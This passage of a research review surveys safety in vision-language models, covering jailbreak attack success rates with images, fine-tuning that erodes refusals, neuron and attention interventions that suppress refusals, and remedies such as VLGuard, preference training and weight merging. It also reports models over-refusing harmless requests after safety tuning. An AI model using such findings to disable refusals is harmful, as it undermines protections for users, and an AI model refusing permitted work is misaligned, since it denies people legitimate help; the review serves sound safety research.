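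Other studies agree in part. *Curvature-Aware Safety Restoration in LLMs Fine-Tuning* concludes that fine-tuning shifts safety behaviour to less influential weights without erasing it. Openly harmful data seems to do deeper damage. *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports that ten harmful examples weakened the internal directions linked to refusal in Llama 3.1 and changed where they pointed. It concludes that general forgetting alone doesn't explain the loss.

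### Adding refusals of harmless requests

Wang and colleagues tested their idea of a compliance bias by adding refusals that teach nothing about harm. They took questions about medical images and replaced an answer in each with "I'm sorry, but I cannot assist with your request". In one experiment, they fine-tuned the finished LLaVA-1.5 on 2,000 of these examples and 5,000 ordinary ones. In another, they added the refusals to the instruction data and repeated stage two.

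| Test | Original | Tuned afterwards | 2% refusals in stage two | 5% refusals in stage two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASR on MM-SafetyBench (images) | 96.4% | 5.6% | 58.9% | 60.1% |
| ASR on FigStep (images) | 100% | 0.2% | 99.4% | 99.8% |
| Refusals of XSTest's harmful text | 75.5% | 82.0% | 77.0% | 73.0% |
| Answers to XSTest's harmless text | 92.0% | 90.4% | 89.2% | 91.2% |

The model tuned afterwards refused selectively. Refusals made up 29% of its training data, but it refused nearly all the harmful image requests and answered 99.9% of requests sampled from LLaVA's own data. Wang and colleagues conclude that the model could still recognise harm, but a habit of answering had hidden this ability.

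The model may instead have learned to refuse unfamiliar images. All the refusal examples used medical images, while the ordinary examples came from LLaVA's usual data. On a different set of harmless image instructions, the share the model answered fell from 100% to 88.4%. The researchers attribute this to the many requests for image descriptions among the medical examples. Testing the model on harmless requests in the same visual format as FigStep and MM-SafetyBench would show whether it was responding to the harm or to the format.

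The results for text give little support to the habit explanation. Adding about 13,000 refusals to stage two (the 2% version) barely changed how often the model refused harmful text. This test isn't decisive, because every added refusal came with an image, and the model may have learned to refuse only when an image is present. Adding refusals of harmless text-only requests would be a fairer test.

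### Later tuning on harmful data

A VLM's safety can erode again after release if someone fine-tunes it on openly harmful data. This is a separate problem, because the model learns bad behaviour directly from the data.

In *Narrow Fine-Tuning Erodes Safety Alignment in Vision-Language Agents*, Gulati and Raval (2026) used LoRA to train Gemma3-4B on 1,500 examples that paired photographs of faces with racist stereotypes. They then tested the model on unrelated questions, 250 with images and 150 without. Another model rated three answers to each question from 0 to 100 for misalignment, meaning harmful or prejudiced content, and the researchers kept the worst of the three ratings.

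| LoRA rank | Average score with images | Average score on text |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 39.1 | 1.2 |
| 128 | 70.7 | 41.2 |

The original model scored 1.4 on the image questions. The gap between the image and text scores doesn't isolate the effect of an image, because the two tests use different questions and all the harmful training examples included photographs. The scores also don't measure refusals, since the test questions were ordinary.

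Gulati and Raval report that a mixture with only 10% harmful examples raised the image score to 39.1. That score and its margin of error are identical to those for rank 8 with entirely harmful data, so one of the two results may be a copying error. The rank 8 result is still a warning for anyone who fine-tunes a VLM, because a text-only test would have shown almost no change.

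## Does the model refuse harm that is shown and not written?

VLMs refuse harmful requests less reliably when the harm is shown in a picture than when it is written. Li and colleagues gave ten recent models the same harmful requests in different forms. On average, the models refused 93% of them as plain text, 88% as writing inside an image, and 65% when a picture showed the harmful subject. Models also miss dangers that arise only from the combination of an image and a request, often even though they can identify the dangerous object when asked about it.

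### Three places for the harm

The harm in a request with an image can come from three places:

- The text. Someone asks how to read a colleague's private messages and attaches a photograph of an office. The request is harmful with or without the photograph.
- The image. Someone asks for the steps of the activity in a photograph, which shows a person spraying graffiti on a train.
- The combination. Someone asks "Can I eat this?" about an apple, and the photograph shows mould on it. The question is harmless, and so is a picture of a mouldy apple.

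There is no sharp boundary between harmful images and harm that comes from combining an image with text, because most images do no harm without an accompanying request. Researchers usually call an image harmful if it openly shows something like drugs, weapons or violence.

Xiao and colleagues tested four models on HoliSafe, a benchmark with every combination of harmful and harmless text and images. The table gives the attack success rate (ASR).

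| Model | Harmful text, harmless image | Harmful text and image | Harmless text, harmful image | Combined harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 33.3% | 27.1% | 92.5% | 56.7% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 52.2% | 41.3% | 96.7% | 82.2% |
| InternVL2-8B | 52.7% | 40.9% | 92.2% | 79.5% |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 79.6% | 75.7% | 99.8% | 91.1% |

All four models did worst when only the image was harmful, and next worst on combined harm. When the text was harmful, the attack success rate was 4 to 12 points lower with a harmful image than with a harmless one, so the models may have used the images to some extent.

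However, the four groups contain different requests, some of which may be easier to refuse. Xiao and colleagues also scored some of their benchmarks by searching responses for refusal phrases. If they did so here, a harmless description of a harmful picture would count as a successful attack, which could partly explain the rates above 90%.

### The same request in different forms

Li and colleagues made a more controlled comparison. For each of 472 harmful requests, they tested every combination of eight image conditions and three kinds of text, for about 11,300 tests per model. The image conditions were no image, a blank image, random noise, an everyday photograph, a picture of the harmful subject, and the harmful request in print, in handwriting or on a poster. The text was either the harmful request, an unrelated harmless question, or a neutral request to list the steps of the activity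 in the image. GPT-4o labelled each response as refusal or compliance.

The table gives refusal rates for four of the combinations. "Harmful writing" means the printed version.

| Model | Harmful text, no image | Harmful text, harmful picture | Neutral text, harmful picture | Neutral text, harmful writing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 90.7% | 76.9% | 62.1% | 78.8% |
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 85.6% | 95.6% | 56.3% | 72.3% |
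| Qwen3-VL-8B | 97.0% | 98.1% | 89.2% | 95.1% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 97.8% | 96.8% | 88.7% | 97.6% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 92.3% | 91.5% | 57.8% | 89.2% |
| InternVL3.5-14B | 90.9% | 87.4% | 55.4% | 87.1% |
| Qwen3.5-9B (native) | 99.6% | 98.1% | 93.4% | 100.0% |
| Qwen3.5-9B-Thinking (native) | 98.5% | 97.5% | 50.8% | 93.9% |
| Gemma-4-31B (native) | 94.5% | 99.5% | 89.1% | 99.5% |
| GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking (native) | 79.2% | 67.8% | 10.4% | 61.7% |

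When the text was directly harmful, five of the ten models refused more than 90% of requests regardless of the image. Qwen2.5-VL-7B's refusal rate fell from 90.7% without an image to 76.9% with a harmful one. In about half the cases where it stopped refusing, it mentioned the image before complying. Qwen3-VL-2B, by contrast, refused more often with any image, even a blank one, than with none.

With the neutral request, models refused 10.4% to 93.4% of harmful pictures and 61.7% to 100% of harmful writing. Every model refused the writing more often than the pictures. Li and colleagues suggest that models read the words in the image and respond to them much as they do to ordinary text.

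The two versions of Qwen3.5-9B refused harmful text about equally often, but the thinking version, which reasons before it answers, refused only 50.8% of harmful pictures, compared with 93.4% for the other version. Longer reasoning may lead the model to interpret the picture as harmless, though the study didn't test this.

Some of the gap in refusals between pictures and writing may be reasonable. A picture of a knife doesn't show what the user wants to do with it, so a model could respond with steps for chopping vegetables. The judge had to label such an answer as either refusal or compliance.

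Refusal rates for text are high partly because of how Li and colleagues chose the requests. They kept only those that at least eight of the ten models refused as plain text, which removed more than half of the 992 requests that had passed their quality check. This selection can also create a small artificial drop in refusals when an image is added, because a model that only just refused a request as text might answer it after any change to the input. The drop for Qwen2.5-VL-7B is probably real, because it refused 90.9% of the requests with an everyday photograph and 76.9% with a harmful picture, and the selection used neither condition.

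Without tests of the base language models, the results also don't show how much safety the VLMs lost in training.

Images also led models to refuse harmless questions. Qwen3-VL-2B refused 41.6% of them when they came with a harmful picture, and the other nine models refused between 3.5% and 25.4%. The harm in the picture explains little of this, because everyday photographs had nearly the same effect in most models. Qwen3-VL-2B refused 37.1% of harmless questions with an everyday photograph and 6.1% with no image. The questions had nothing to do with the photographs, so in some of these "refusals" the model may only have been pointing out the mismatch.

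### The search for refusal neurons

Li and colleagues then looked for the individual neurons that cause refusals. They used the same basic procedure for text and for images:

1. They recorded the activation of each neuron for harmful requests that the model refused and harmless requests that it answered.
2. They used simple classifiers to find neurons that differed most between the two groups. This cut roughly a million candidates to about 2,000.
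3. They replaced the activations of the top candidates, one neuron at a time, with their averages on harmless requests. If the probability of a refusal opening fell much more than it did for 300 control neurons, they counted the neuron as a safety neuron.
4. They held these neurons at their harmless averages and repeated the search twice, because other neurons can take over when the main ones stop working.

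For text, the search found 48 to 130 neurons per model. Fixing them all at their average activations on harmless inputs lowered the refusal rate for directly harmful requests by an average of 43 percentage points across the eight image conditions. The drop was 87 points for Qwen3-VL-2B but only 8 for Qwen3.5-9B. Accuracy on the knowledge test MMLU changed by at most 0.3 points in the seven models tested, so the neurons are fairly specific to refusal.

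For harmful pictures with the neutral request, the search found 0 to 9 neurons per model, even though it covered more parts of each layer. Those neurons didn't generalise to new pictures. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a single neuron accounted for 40 points of the refusal rate on pictures similar to those used to find it, but had no effect on a different set.

When a model refuses a harmful picture, it seems to rely partly on the same neurons it uses to refuse harmful text. Holding these text neurons at their average values for harmless inputs reduced refusals of harmful pictures by about 20 points on average, whereas doing the same to the visual neurons usually increased refusals slightly.

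The natively multimodal models show the same pattern, with 51 to 130 text neurons and 0 to 9 visual ones. Gemma-4-31B has no visual neurons, although it refused more than 90% of the pictures used in the search. GLM-4.1V also has none, but that result is uninformative because the model refused only 5.7% of the pictures, which left little refusal behaviour to trace.

In some models, the text neurons affect the wording of a refusal more than the decision to refuse. After the intervention, Qwen3.5-9B used far fewer stock phrases such as "I cannot", but the judge still counted most of its answers as refusals.

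Li and colleagues also removed directions from the hidden states instead of single neurons. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, removing five directions linked to harmful text lowered refusals by 5 points, and removing fifty lowered them by 6. For pictures, the drop grew from 33 to 53 points. They conclude that visual safety is spread over many more directions than text safety. The evidence for this is weaker than it looks, because removing fifty random directions also lowered refusals of pictures by 25 points. After subtracting the effect of random directions, the drop grew only from 22 to 28 points.

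Li and colleagues list four limitations:

- They intervened only in the language model, so they can't rule out safety mechanisms in the vision encoder, the projector or the pattern of attention. They also can't tell whether the spread over many directions is specific to safety or common to all visual information.
- One dataset supplied 82.5% of the harmful pictures used in the search.
- The behavioural tests cover only requests that most of the models refuse as text.
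- A single judge model scored the refusals.

### Models often recognise the hazards they miss

A model can fail on combined harm because it doesn't recognise what is in the image, or because it recognises the hazard but doesn't connect it to the request. *Where Verdicts Form and Hazards Get Lost* (Dehghan Tarzjani, Azizi and colleagues, 2026) introduces the benchmark SSU-Bench to distinguish these two failures.

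SSU-Bench consists of pairs of nearly identical inputs, one safe and one unsafe. In 57 text pairs, the image stays the same and one word of the request changes. For example, a photograph of a cliff edge appears with both "Can I stand behind the railing?" and "Can I stand beyond the railing?" In 60 image pairs, the request stays the same and a small region of the image changes, such as a traffic light turning red or a crack appearing in a bicycle helmet.

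The researchers told each model to answer "Yes" if the image and request were safe together and "No" if they were unsafe. For the image pairs, they separately asked about the changed detail, such as whether the traffic light was red.

| Image pairs (out of 60) | Qwen2.5-VL-32B | InternVL3-8B | Gemma-3-12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detail identified in both images | 51 | 48 | 48 |
| Both safety verdicts correct | 28 | 15 | 23 |
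| Unsafe images judged safe | 24 | 39 | 15 |
| Of these, hazard identified | 19 | 30 | 12 |
| Safe images judged unsafe | 8 | 8 | 22 |

Together, the three models judged 78 unsafe images safe, and in 61 of those cases the model correctly identified the hazard when asked. In 54 of the 61 cases, the model also correctly answered "No" for the safe image, so a habit of answering "Yes" doesn't explain the result. Two newer models gave similar results. When asked, Gemma-4-26B identified the hazard in 25 of the 32 unsafe images it had judged safe, and Muse Glimmer 30B did so in 22 of 24.

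Xiao and colleagues reached a similar conclusion by reading 200 unsafe answers from Qwen3-VL-8B. In 63% of them, the model responded to the risky part of the input but did not treat it as a safety problem. In one case, it recognised that the pictured object was a firearm and then gave tips for swapping its parts. The other 37% showed no sign that the model had noticed the risk. It may have recognised some of those risks too, since an answer doesn't mention everything a model can identify.

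### How a safety verdict forms

Dehghan Tarzjani and colleagues used a method called activation patching to find where in the model the hazard gets lost. With the traffic light, it works like this:

1. Run the model on the green-light image and save its hidden states.
2. Run it on the red-light image with the same question.
3. At one layer, replace the hidden state at a chosen position with the saved state from the green-light run.
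4. Let the remaining layers run as usual, and check how far the verdict moves towards "safe".

The result is a number called recovery:

recovery = (P_patched − P_unsafe) ÷ (P_safe − P_unsafe)

Each P is the probability the model gives to "safe". Suppose P is 0.9 for the green light and 0.1 for the red light, and patching raises the red-light probability to 0.7. Recovery is then (0.7 − 0.1) ÷ (0.9 − 0.1) = 0.75. A high value means the patched position at that layer carries most of the information the model uses for its verdict.

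By repeating this for many layers and positions, the researchers found three stages:

1. In the early layers, the changed word or image region carries the information. Patching the word restored almost the whole safe verdict. Patching the image region gave an average recovery of 0.34 to 0.57, compared with at most 0.02 for the same number of random image tokens.
2. In the middle layers, the text after the image carries it. This text is identical in both versions of an image pair, so its hidden states can differ only because attention has brought in information from the image.
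3. From a certain layer onwards, the final input position carries it. Patching this position had almost no effect before that layer, and gave a recovery of 0.91 to 0.96 from that layer on.

The last stage begins 54% to 70% of the way through the model, at nearly the same layer for text pairs and image pairs.

The researchers also blocked attention between chosen positions. When they stopped the final position from attending to the image, at least 92% of the difference between the safe and unsafe verdicts remained, compared with only 24% to 56% when they stopped the text after the image from doing so. Most of the information from the image therefore reaches the verdict through that text.

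The model also represents written and pictured hazards in nearly the same way by the final position, where the direction that separates safe from unsafe had a cosine similarity of 0.92 between text pairs and image pairs. Li and colleagues found many neurons for text and hardly any for pictures, though the text neurons also affect refusals of pictures. Their findings would fit with this similarity if information from a picture can reach the same late mechanism as text but often doesn't.

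When the model missed a hazard, the changed image region still differed between the safe and unsafe versions as much as it did in pairs the model judged correctly. But the text after the image shifted only 9% to 20% as far towards "unsafe" as in those pairs. When the question was about the changed detail, the shift was 75% to 85% of its normal size. The model could bring the red light into the text when asked about its colour, but mostly failed to do so when asked whether the situation was safe.

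### Strengthening the weak step

If too little information passes from the image to the text, increasing attention to the right part of the image should help. The researchers calculated how far each image token would push the text towards "unsafe" if the model attended only to that token. They then multiplied the text's attention weights for the top 10% of these tokens by 32, before rescaling the weights to add up to 1.

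Suppose the text attends equally to 100 image tokens, so ten of them get 10% of the attention. The change raises the combined weight of those ten from 10 to 320, while the other 90 tokens keep a combined weight of 90. The ten then get 320 ÷ 410, or about 78%, of the attention.

This boost recovered 32 of 59 missed hazards. The researchers had excluded two of the original 61 cases because the model also judged the safe image unsafe. Alternatives such as boosting all image tokens or shifting the threshold for "unsafe" recovered at most 18. The boost also caused false alarms on 15 of the 142 safe images that the models had previously judged correctly. Applying it in later layers recovered only one hazard, which is good evidence that the information is lost at the earlier step.

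The method also helped on MSSBench, a benchmark that pairs the same request with a safe and an unsafe scene. Out of 600 pairs, the number judged correctly rose from 107 to 137 for Qwen2.5-VL, from 72 to 187 for InternVL3 and from 191 to 290 for Gemma-3. All three models still got more than half of the pairs wrong.

The main limitation is that the models gave yes-or-no verdicts on safety instead of deciding whether to refuse a request. The instruction to judge safety may have made them better at detecting hazards than they would be in an ordinary conversation. SSU-Bench has only 117 pairs, and most of its cases involve everyday accidents or privacy lapses rather than malicious requests. The study covers only models with public weights, and the boost requires access to a model's attention.

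### Benchmarks that give the harm away

Some image benchmarks can't show whether a model understands a harmful image, because the text already describes the harm. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *VLSBench*, call this visual safety information leakage. If J is a judge that classifies an input as safe or unsafe, T is the text and I is the image, leakage means that

J(T, I) = J(T) = unsafe

For example, a picture of a gambling site might come with a request that mentions an online gambling site. A model can refuse the request without using the picture.

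Hu and colleagues used Llama Guard 3 Vision as the judge on four benchmarks. SafeBench comes from the FigStep paper, but in the version they tested, the text repeats what the image shows.

| Benchmark | Unsafe with text and image | Also unsafe from the text alone |
|---|---|---|
| SafeBench | 54.8% | 54.4% |
| JailbreakV | 65.4% | 65.0% |
| HarmBench (image version) | 30.9% | 30.0% |
| VLSafe | 91.4% | 91.1% |

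The image made a difference in fewer than 1% of cases. However, a judge that relied mostly on text would give this result even if the images mattered. Hu and colleagues ran a more convincing experiment, in which they trained LLaVA-1.5 7B for safety with either text alone or images and text, then measured the share of safe responses.

| Safety training | SafeBench | VLSafe | VLSBench |
|---|---|---|---|
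| None | 50.6% | 25.3% | 6.6% |
| Text examples only | 96.4% | 99.6% | 14.0% |
| Examples with images | 99.2% | 96.0% | 21.3% |

On SafeBench and VLSafe, a model that had never trained on harmful images looked almost perfectly safe. On VLSBench, which Hu and colleagues designed to avoid leakage, it gave safe responses to only 14% of requests. The size of the drop is uncertain because they used GPT-4o as the judge for VLSBench and a text-only version of Llama Guard for the other two benchmarks.

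VLSBench started from harmful requests that AI models wrote about dangerous objects and scenes. GPT-4o then rewrote each request to remove the harmful wording but keep the meaning, so that the harm was clear only from the picture. Another model generated many of the pictures, and the rest came from existing datasets. After pairs of requests and pictures that didn't match or were safe were filtered out, 2,241 remained. In one of them, a picture of drugs and syringes accompanies a question about getting fast results from "this equipment".

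On VLSBench, GPT-4o gave safe responses to only 21.4% of the requests, Llama 3.2 Vision 11B to 26.3%, and Gemini 1.5 Pro to 49.8%. Text-only safety training raised Qwen2-VL-7B's score from 13.8% to 67.4%, but was much less effective on LLaVA. Safety training on text can therefore carry over to images in some models, but a benchmark with leakage can't show whether it has.

Benchmarks with leakage are still useful for testing whether adding an image stops a model from refusing harmful text, and LLaVA-1.5 failed that test badly on VLSafe. But a high score on them doesn't show that a model would refuse harm that appears only in the picture.

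### Would a written description help?

Images do not seem to be the whole problem, because models also respond unsafely when a caption replaces the image. Hu and colleagues tested this on 200 VLSBench requests. With captions, the share of safe responses rose from 16.0% to 22.5% for Qwen2-VL-7B but fell from 17.0% to 11.5% for InternVL2.5-8B. Two text-only chat models given the captions, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B, responded safely to only 22.0% and 33.5% of the requests, respectively.

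Captions didn't help on SSU-Bench's text pairs either. Qwen2.5-VL-32B judged 43 of the 57 pairs correctly with the image and 42 with a caption. InternVL3 scored 39 and 38, and Gemma-3 scored 28 and 24.

A caption may leave out the dangerous detail, so these tests don't fully separate vision from reasoning. But they suggest that many language models are poor at inferring danger from context even when the whole input is text. A VLM that fails on combined harm therefore hasn't necessarily lost its earlier safety training, since the base language model may never have learned to refuse such requests.

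### Results that don't fit the pattern

Scores for newer models vary widely between studies, as they do for LLaVA-type models. In *ContraSafe-VL*, Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) also tested Qwen3-VL-8B on three of the benchmarks that Xiao and colleagues used.

| Safe responses from Qwen3-VL-8B | Xiao and colleagues | Wu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| VLSBench | 65.9% | 95.3% |
| SIUO (combined harm) | 53.3% | 98.2% |
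| MM-SafetyBench | 56.9% | 97.0% |

The judges or other test settings are again the likely cause. *Can Vision-Language Models Stay Helpful When Facing Implicit Risks?* (Deng, Xing and colleagues, 2026) reports unsafe rates of 30% to over 64% for current VLMs on combined harm, which is closer to the results of Xiao and colleagues. In the tests by Wu and colleagues, Qwen3-VL-8B's worst score was 60.0%, on JailbreakV, where the harm is in the text but often disguised as a jailbreak. Harm in text is easier to refuse when it's stated plainly, but not necessarily when it's disguised.

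Adding a harmless picture to a harmful written request can also make a model more likely to comply. In *Lingua-SafetyBench* (2026), a multilingual test, the average ASR for harmful text in widely used languages was 19.1% without an image, 34.4% with random noise and 43.8% with a harmless picture related to the request. For other languages, the figures were 28.2%, 36.3% and 47.9%. Li and colleagues found no such effect with everyday photographs, perhaps because the photographs were unrelated to the requests and most models refuse the requests they chose.

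Models sometimes revealed private information less often when it appeared in an image than when it was written as text. *VisualLeakBench* (2026) tested whether models would reveal personal data under manipulative prompts. Gemini 3 Flash did so in 89.6% of cases when the data was plain text and 60.6% when it was inside an image. For GPT-5.2, the rates were 66.7% and 38.2%. The text-only test had only 48 prompts, but the differences are large.

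Models can also refuse harmless requests because of an image. Wu and colleagues give the example of a model that refuses to write an article condemning domestic violence because the attached picture is disturbing. Information that suggests harmful intent can worsen this problem. Deng and colleagues gave Qwen3-VL-4B notes from an existing dataset about what each user might intend. Some of the notes assumed harmful motives without evidence. The share of answers that opened with a refusal rose from 12.9% to 45.0%, while the share that were both safe and helpful fell from 25.0% to 11.7%.

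When they replaced these with notes limited to what the image and text supported, 41.7% of answers were both safe and helpful, and only 12.1% opened with a refusal. With the same kind of notes taken from other requests, 23.3% of answers were both safe and helpful, slightly fewer than with no notes. The improvement therefore came from information about the particular image and request, not from a general reminder to be careful.

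## Can safety be kept or restored, and at what cost?

Training on a few thousand safety examples can restore most of a VLM's refusals, including refusals of harmful pictures. The model usually also refuses more harmless requests afterward, and some methods lower its scores on visual tests. These side effects vary widely depending on how much ordinary data developers add to the safety examples, and estimates of them depend on whether the test includes harmless requests that look alarming.

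Developers can try to keep or restore safety at several points. In stage one, they can bring image vectors closer to word vectors, as ReGap does. In stage two, they can freeze some of the language model's layers or mix safety examples into the instruction data. Once the VLM is finished, they can train it further on safety examples or preferences, or average its weights with those of another model. They can also correct its hidden states while it answers. ReGap and layer freezing have prevented only part of the loss, and correcting hidden states often fails when the harm isn't in the text. Most remedies therefore rely on safety training during or after stage two.

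### VLGuard and SPA-VL

Zong and colleagues built VLGuard, the first public safety training set for VLMs. It has 2,000 training images, 977 harmful and 1,023 harmless, on privacy, risky behaviour, deception and hateful speech. Each harmful image has one instruction, with an answer that explains what is wrong. Each harmless image has two instructions, a harmless one with an ordinary answer and a harmful one with a refusal. GPT-4 with vision wrote all 3,023 instruction-answer pairs.

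SPA-VL is a preference dataset. Each example has an image, a question, a better response and a worse one, which suits methods such as DPO. Deng and colleagues tested a model trained on 30,000 of these examples, about ten times as many as VLGuard contains.

Zong and colleagues mixed VLGuard into LLaVA-1.5's stage-two training data, where it made up less than 0.5% of the total. Separately, they fine-tuned the finished model on VLGuard and 5,000 ordinary examples. The table gives results for the 7-billion-parameter model. Any response without a typical refusal phrase counts as an answer.

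| Share of requests | Vicuna | LLaVA-1.5 | VLGuard in stage two | VLGuard afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful text answered | 3.3% | 6.5% | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| Harmful text with a simple jailbreak answered | 69.4% | 78.3% | 10.6% | 13.1% |
| FigStep requests answered | – | 90.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Harmful VLGuard images answered | – | 72.6% | 0.9% | 0.2% |
| XSTest's harmless text refused | 26.0% | 8.8% | 17.6% | 19.2% |

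Both tuned models were safer than Vicuna on these tests and still refused fewer harmless prompts. Average scores on visual tests did not fall, and tuning afterwards took less than an hour on two A100 GPUs.

The ordinary examples were essential for limiting refusals of harmless prompts. When Zong and colleagues tuned the model on VLGuard alone, it refused 58.4% of the harmless prompts in XSTest. Adding 5,000 examples from LLaVA's own data reduced that to 19.2%, and 5,000 text-only examples from Alpaca worked just as well.

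Zong and colleagues also varied the amount of safety data from 100 to 2,000 examples. A small number was enough to make the model refuse direct harmful requests, while its resistance to the jailbreak kept improving with more. The training carried over to a kind of harm it didn't cover. After tuning on 500 images that didn't include any about privacy, the model answered none of the harmful privacy images in VLGuard's test set.

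### The same data on harder tests

Lee and colleagues compared several remedies and found larger drawbacks. They trained their Llama 2 chat model on VLGuard, either by mixing it into stage two or in a separate stage afterwards. Because Llama 2 chat had already been through RLHF, they switched to Tulu 2 for preference training. Tulu 2 has the same architecture but had learned only from example answers. They applied DPO to the finished Tulu VLM, using either SPA-VL or SafeRLHF, a text-only set of safety preferences.

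| Base model and safety training | Text ASR | Image ASR | Harmless text refused | Visual score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 chat, none | 54.4% | 96.2% | 19.6% | 64.3 |
| Llama 2 chat, VLGuard in stage two | 44.8% | 3.1% | 21.2% | 64.1 |
| Llama 2 chat, VLGuard afterwards | 0.7% | 0.7% | 73.2% | 42.3 |
| Tulu 2, none | 64.7% | 95.4% | 14.4% | 65.3 |
| Tulu 2, SafeRLHF preferences | 40.9% | 90.8% | 18.8% | 63.4 |
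| Tulu 2, SPA-VL preferences | 19.5% | 14.0% | 42.0% | 61.3 |

Two of these averages look wrong, though correcting them doesn't change the comparison much. The SafeRLHF model's three visual scores average 64.9, not 63.4, and the SPA-VL model's text average would be about 23% if it were weighted like the other text averages.

Mixing VLGuard data into stage two fixed most image failures with almost no downside. The average attack success rate (ASR) on the image tests was 3.1%, but it was 39.5% on SIUO, which tests for harm that arises from combining an image and text. SIUO has little effect on the average because it has far fewer prompts than MM-SafetyBench. If the three image tests were weighted equally, the average would be 13.3%.

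The mixed model remained unsafe on text, which appears to conflict with the results of Zong and colleagues. Much of the difference comes from the tests used. On SORRY-Bench, which uses direct requests, Lee and colleagues also saw a clear improvement, from 26.2% to 15.8%. On WildJailbreak, whose disguised prompts dominate the text average, the ASR fell only from 58.1% to 48.6%. VLGuard has no text-only examples and few disguised requests, so it gives a model little practice with disguised text prompts.

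Training on VLGuard afterwards brought both attack success rates below 1%, but the model then refused 73.2% of harmless text prompts. The original Llama 2 chat had already refused 68.0%, whereas Vicuna had refused only 27.3%, and the model built on Vicuna refused 92.8% after the same training. A return to the original model's caution could therefore explain the Llama 2 result but not the Vicuna one. A more likely cause in both cases is the lack of ordinary training data, since Lee and colleagues describe this stage as training on VLGuard alone.

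The fall in the visual score from 64.3 to 42.3 comes mostly from one test, MME, where the model's accuracy dropped from 61.2% to 2.0%. Its scores on the other two tests, MMBench and SEED-Bench, fell by only 5.2 and 2.8 points. Guessing on MME's yes-or-no questions would give about 50%, so a model that scores 2.0% is probably refusing or answering in a form that the scoring doesn't accept. This makes it much less useful, even though it can still interpret images.

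The effect of preference training depended heavily on the data. SafeRLHF reduced harmful answers to text by more than a third but barely changed the response to images. SPA-VL reduced both substantially, with an ASR of 7.8% on SIUO, but the model trained on it refused 42.0% of harmless text prompts. Preference training took about 18 hours on four H100 GPUs, compared with about one hour for VLGuard training.

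### Averaging two models' weights

Lee and colleagues recommend weight merging, which needs no training beyond that of the two models it combines. One was the VLM tuned on VLGuard afterwards. The other was the same original VLM tuned on 46,000 multimodal chats, which they call "Chatty". For each weight, they computed

θ_merged = α θ_safe + (1 − α) θ_chatty

and chose α = 0.4, a ratio of 4:6.

Suppose a weight is 0.30 in the original VLM, 0.50 after safety tuning and 0.35 after chat tuning. The merged weight is 0.4 × 0.50 + 0.6 × 0.35 = 0.41. Since both models started from 0.30, this is the same as adding 40% of the safety change and 60% of the chat change to the original weight: 0.30 + 0.4 × 0.20 + 0.6 × 0.05 = 0.41.

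The merged model based on Llama 2 chat had attack success rates of 0.3% for text and 0.7% for images, and a visual score of 61.6. Lee and colleagues' tables don't include an over-refusal rate for this model. They do include over-refusal rates for the Vicuna comparison, in which all the remedies use the same base model.

| Vicuna-based VLM | Text ASR | Image ASR | Harmless text refused | Visual score |
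|---|---|---|---|---|
| No safety training | 58.7% | 97.3% | 25.3% | 61.1 |
| VLGuard in stage two | 51.1% | 8.0% | 27.8% | 60.9 |
| VLGuard afterwards | 1.0% | 1.1% | 92.8% | 39.9 |
| SafeRLHF preferences | 47.7% | 89.9% | 29.5% | 59.2 |
| SPA-VL preferences | 33.9% | 21.3% | 57.0% | 57.2 |
| Merged | 0.8% | 1.1% | 31.1% | 49.4 |

Merging cut over-refusal from 92.8% to 31.1% without making the model less safe. Forty per cent of the safety change was evidently enough to make the model refuse nearly all the harmful prompts, and the rest mostly made it refuse harmless ones. The visual score still fell by almost 12 points, a much larger loss than with Llama 2.

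Lee and colleagues chose the ratio using the same ASR and visual scores they report, so the merged model could score slightly worse on new tests. They also didn't compare merging with the simpler remedy of adding ordinary examples to the VLGuard stage. Zong and colleagues had already found that adding these examples removed most of the over-refusal.

### Does the model learn harm or wording?

A model can score well after safety tuning without having learned what makes a request harmful. In *Safety Mirage*, Chen, Yao and colleagues (2025) counted the words that open VLGuard's training requests. More than 80% of the harmless requests began with the same question word, and "share" appeared only in harmful ones. A model could reduce its training loss by learning to respond to these opening words.

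To test this, they reworded requests from VLGuard's test set so that harmful ones opened like the harmless training examples and harmless ones opened with "share". The table shows the effect on LLaVA-1.5 7B.

| Safety training | Harmful requests answered | After rewording | Harmless requests refused | After rewording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64.3% | 90.3% | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| VLGuard in stage two | 0.2% | 55.0% | 4.5% | 91.8% |
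| VLGuard afterwards | 0.2% | 46.8% | 2.7% | 90.8% |
| Unlearning (RMU) | 1.3% | 10.2% | 1.3% | 7.6% |

The results for harmless requests are the strongest evidence that refusals depend on a surface cue. A new opening made the tuned models refuse about nine in ten requests that they had nearly always answered, but it had no effect on the original model. Hiding the word "share" from the model made a refusal less likely.

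The figures for harmful requests probably overstate the danger. Chen and colleagues tried three rewordings of each request and counted a success if any of them worked, which also raised the original model's rate. With one rewording, the rate for the model with VLGuard in stage two was 24.7%. Their judge also counted any relevant response that wasn't a refusal as unsafe, so a warning could count as harmful. Even so, 24.7% is far above the 0.2% measured on the standard test.

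Chen and colleagues propose machine unlearning instead, which removes a behaviour without teaching a particular reply. Their better method, representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), takes harmful requests with harmful answers and trains the model to reduce

‖M(x) − c v‖²

Here M(x) is the model's hidden state for such an example, v is a random vector and c is a constant that sets its length. The model so loses any useful internal representation of the example. A second loss on ordinary examples preserves the model's other abilities, and accuracy on four visual tests fell by 0.1 to 1.8 points.

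RMU makes the model safe mostly by having it give irrelevant answers to harmful requests, with no explanation to the user. Of its responses to these requests, 94.0% were irrelevant and only 4.8% were refusals. The measure of over-refusal would miss irrelevant answers to harmless requests, because it doesn't count them as refusals. The visual tests would detect such answers to ordinary questions, but not to harmless questions that look alarming.

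### Why estimates of over-refusal differ

Chen and colleagues' results also show that measured over-refusal depends heavily on the test data. The model trained with VLGuard in stage two refused 4.5% of VLGuard's harmless requests but 68.7% of SPA-VL's, before any rewording. The untuned model refused 14.7% of the SPA-VL requests. A developer who tested only on held-out VLGuard data would have missed nearly all of the over-refusal.

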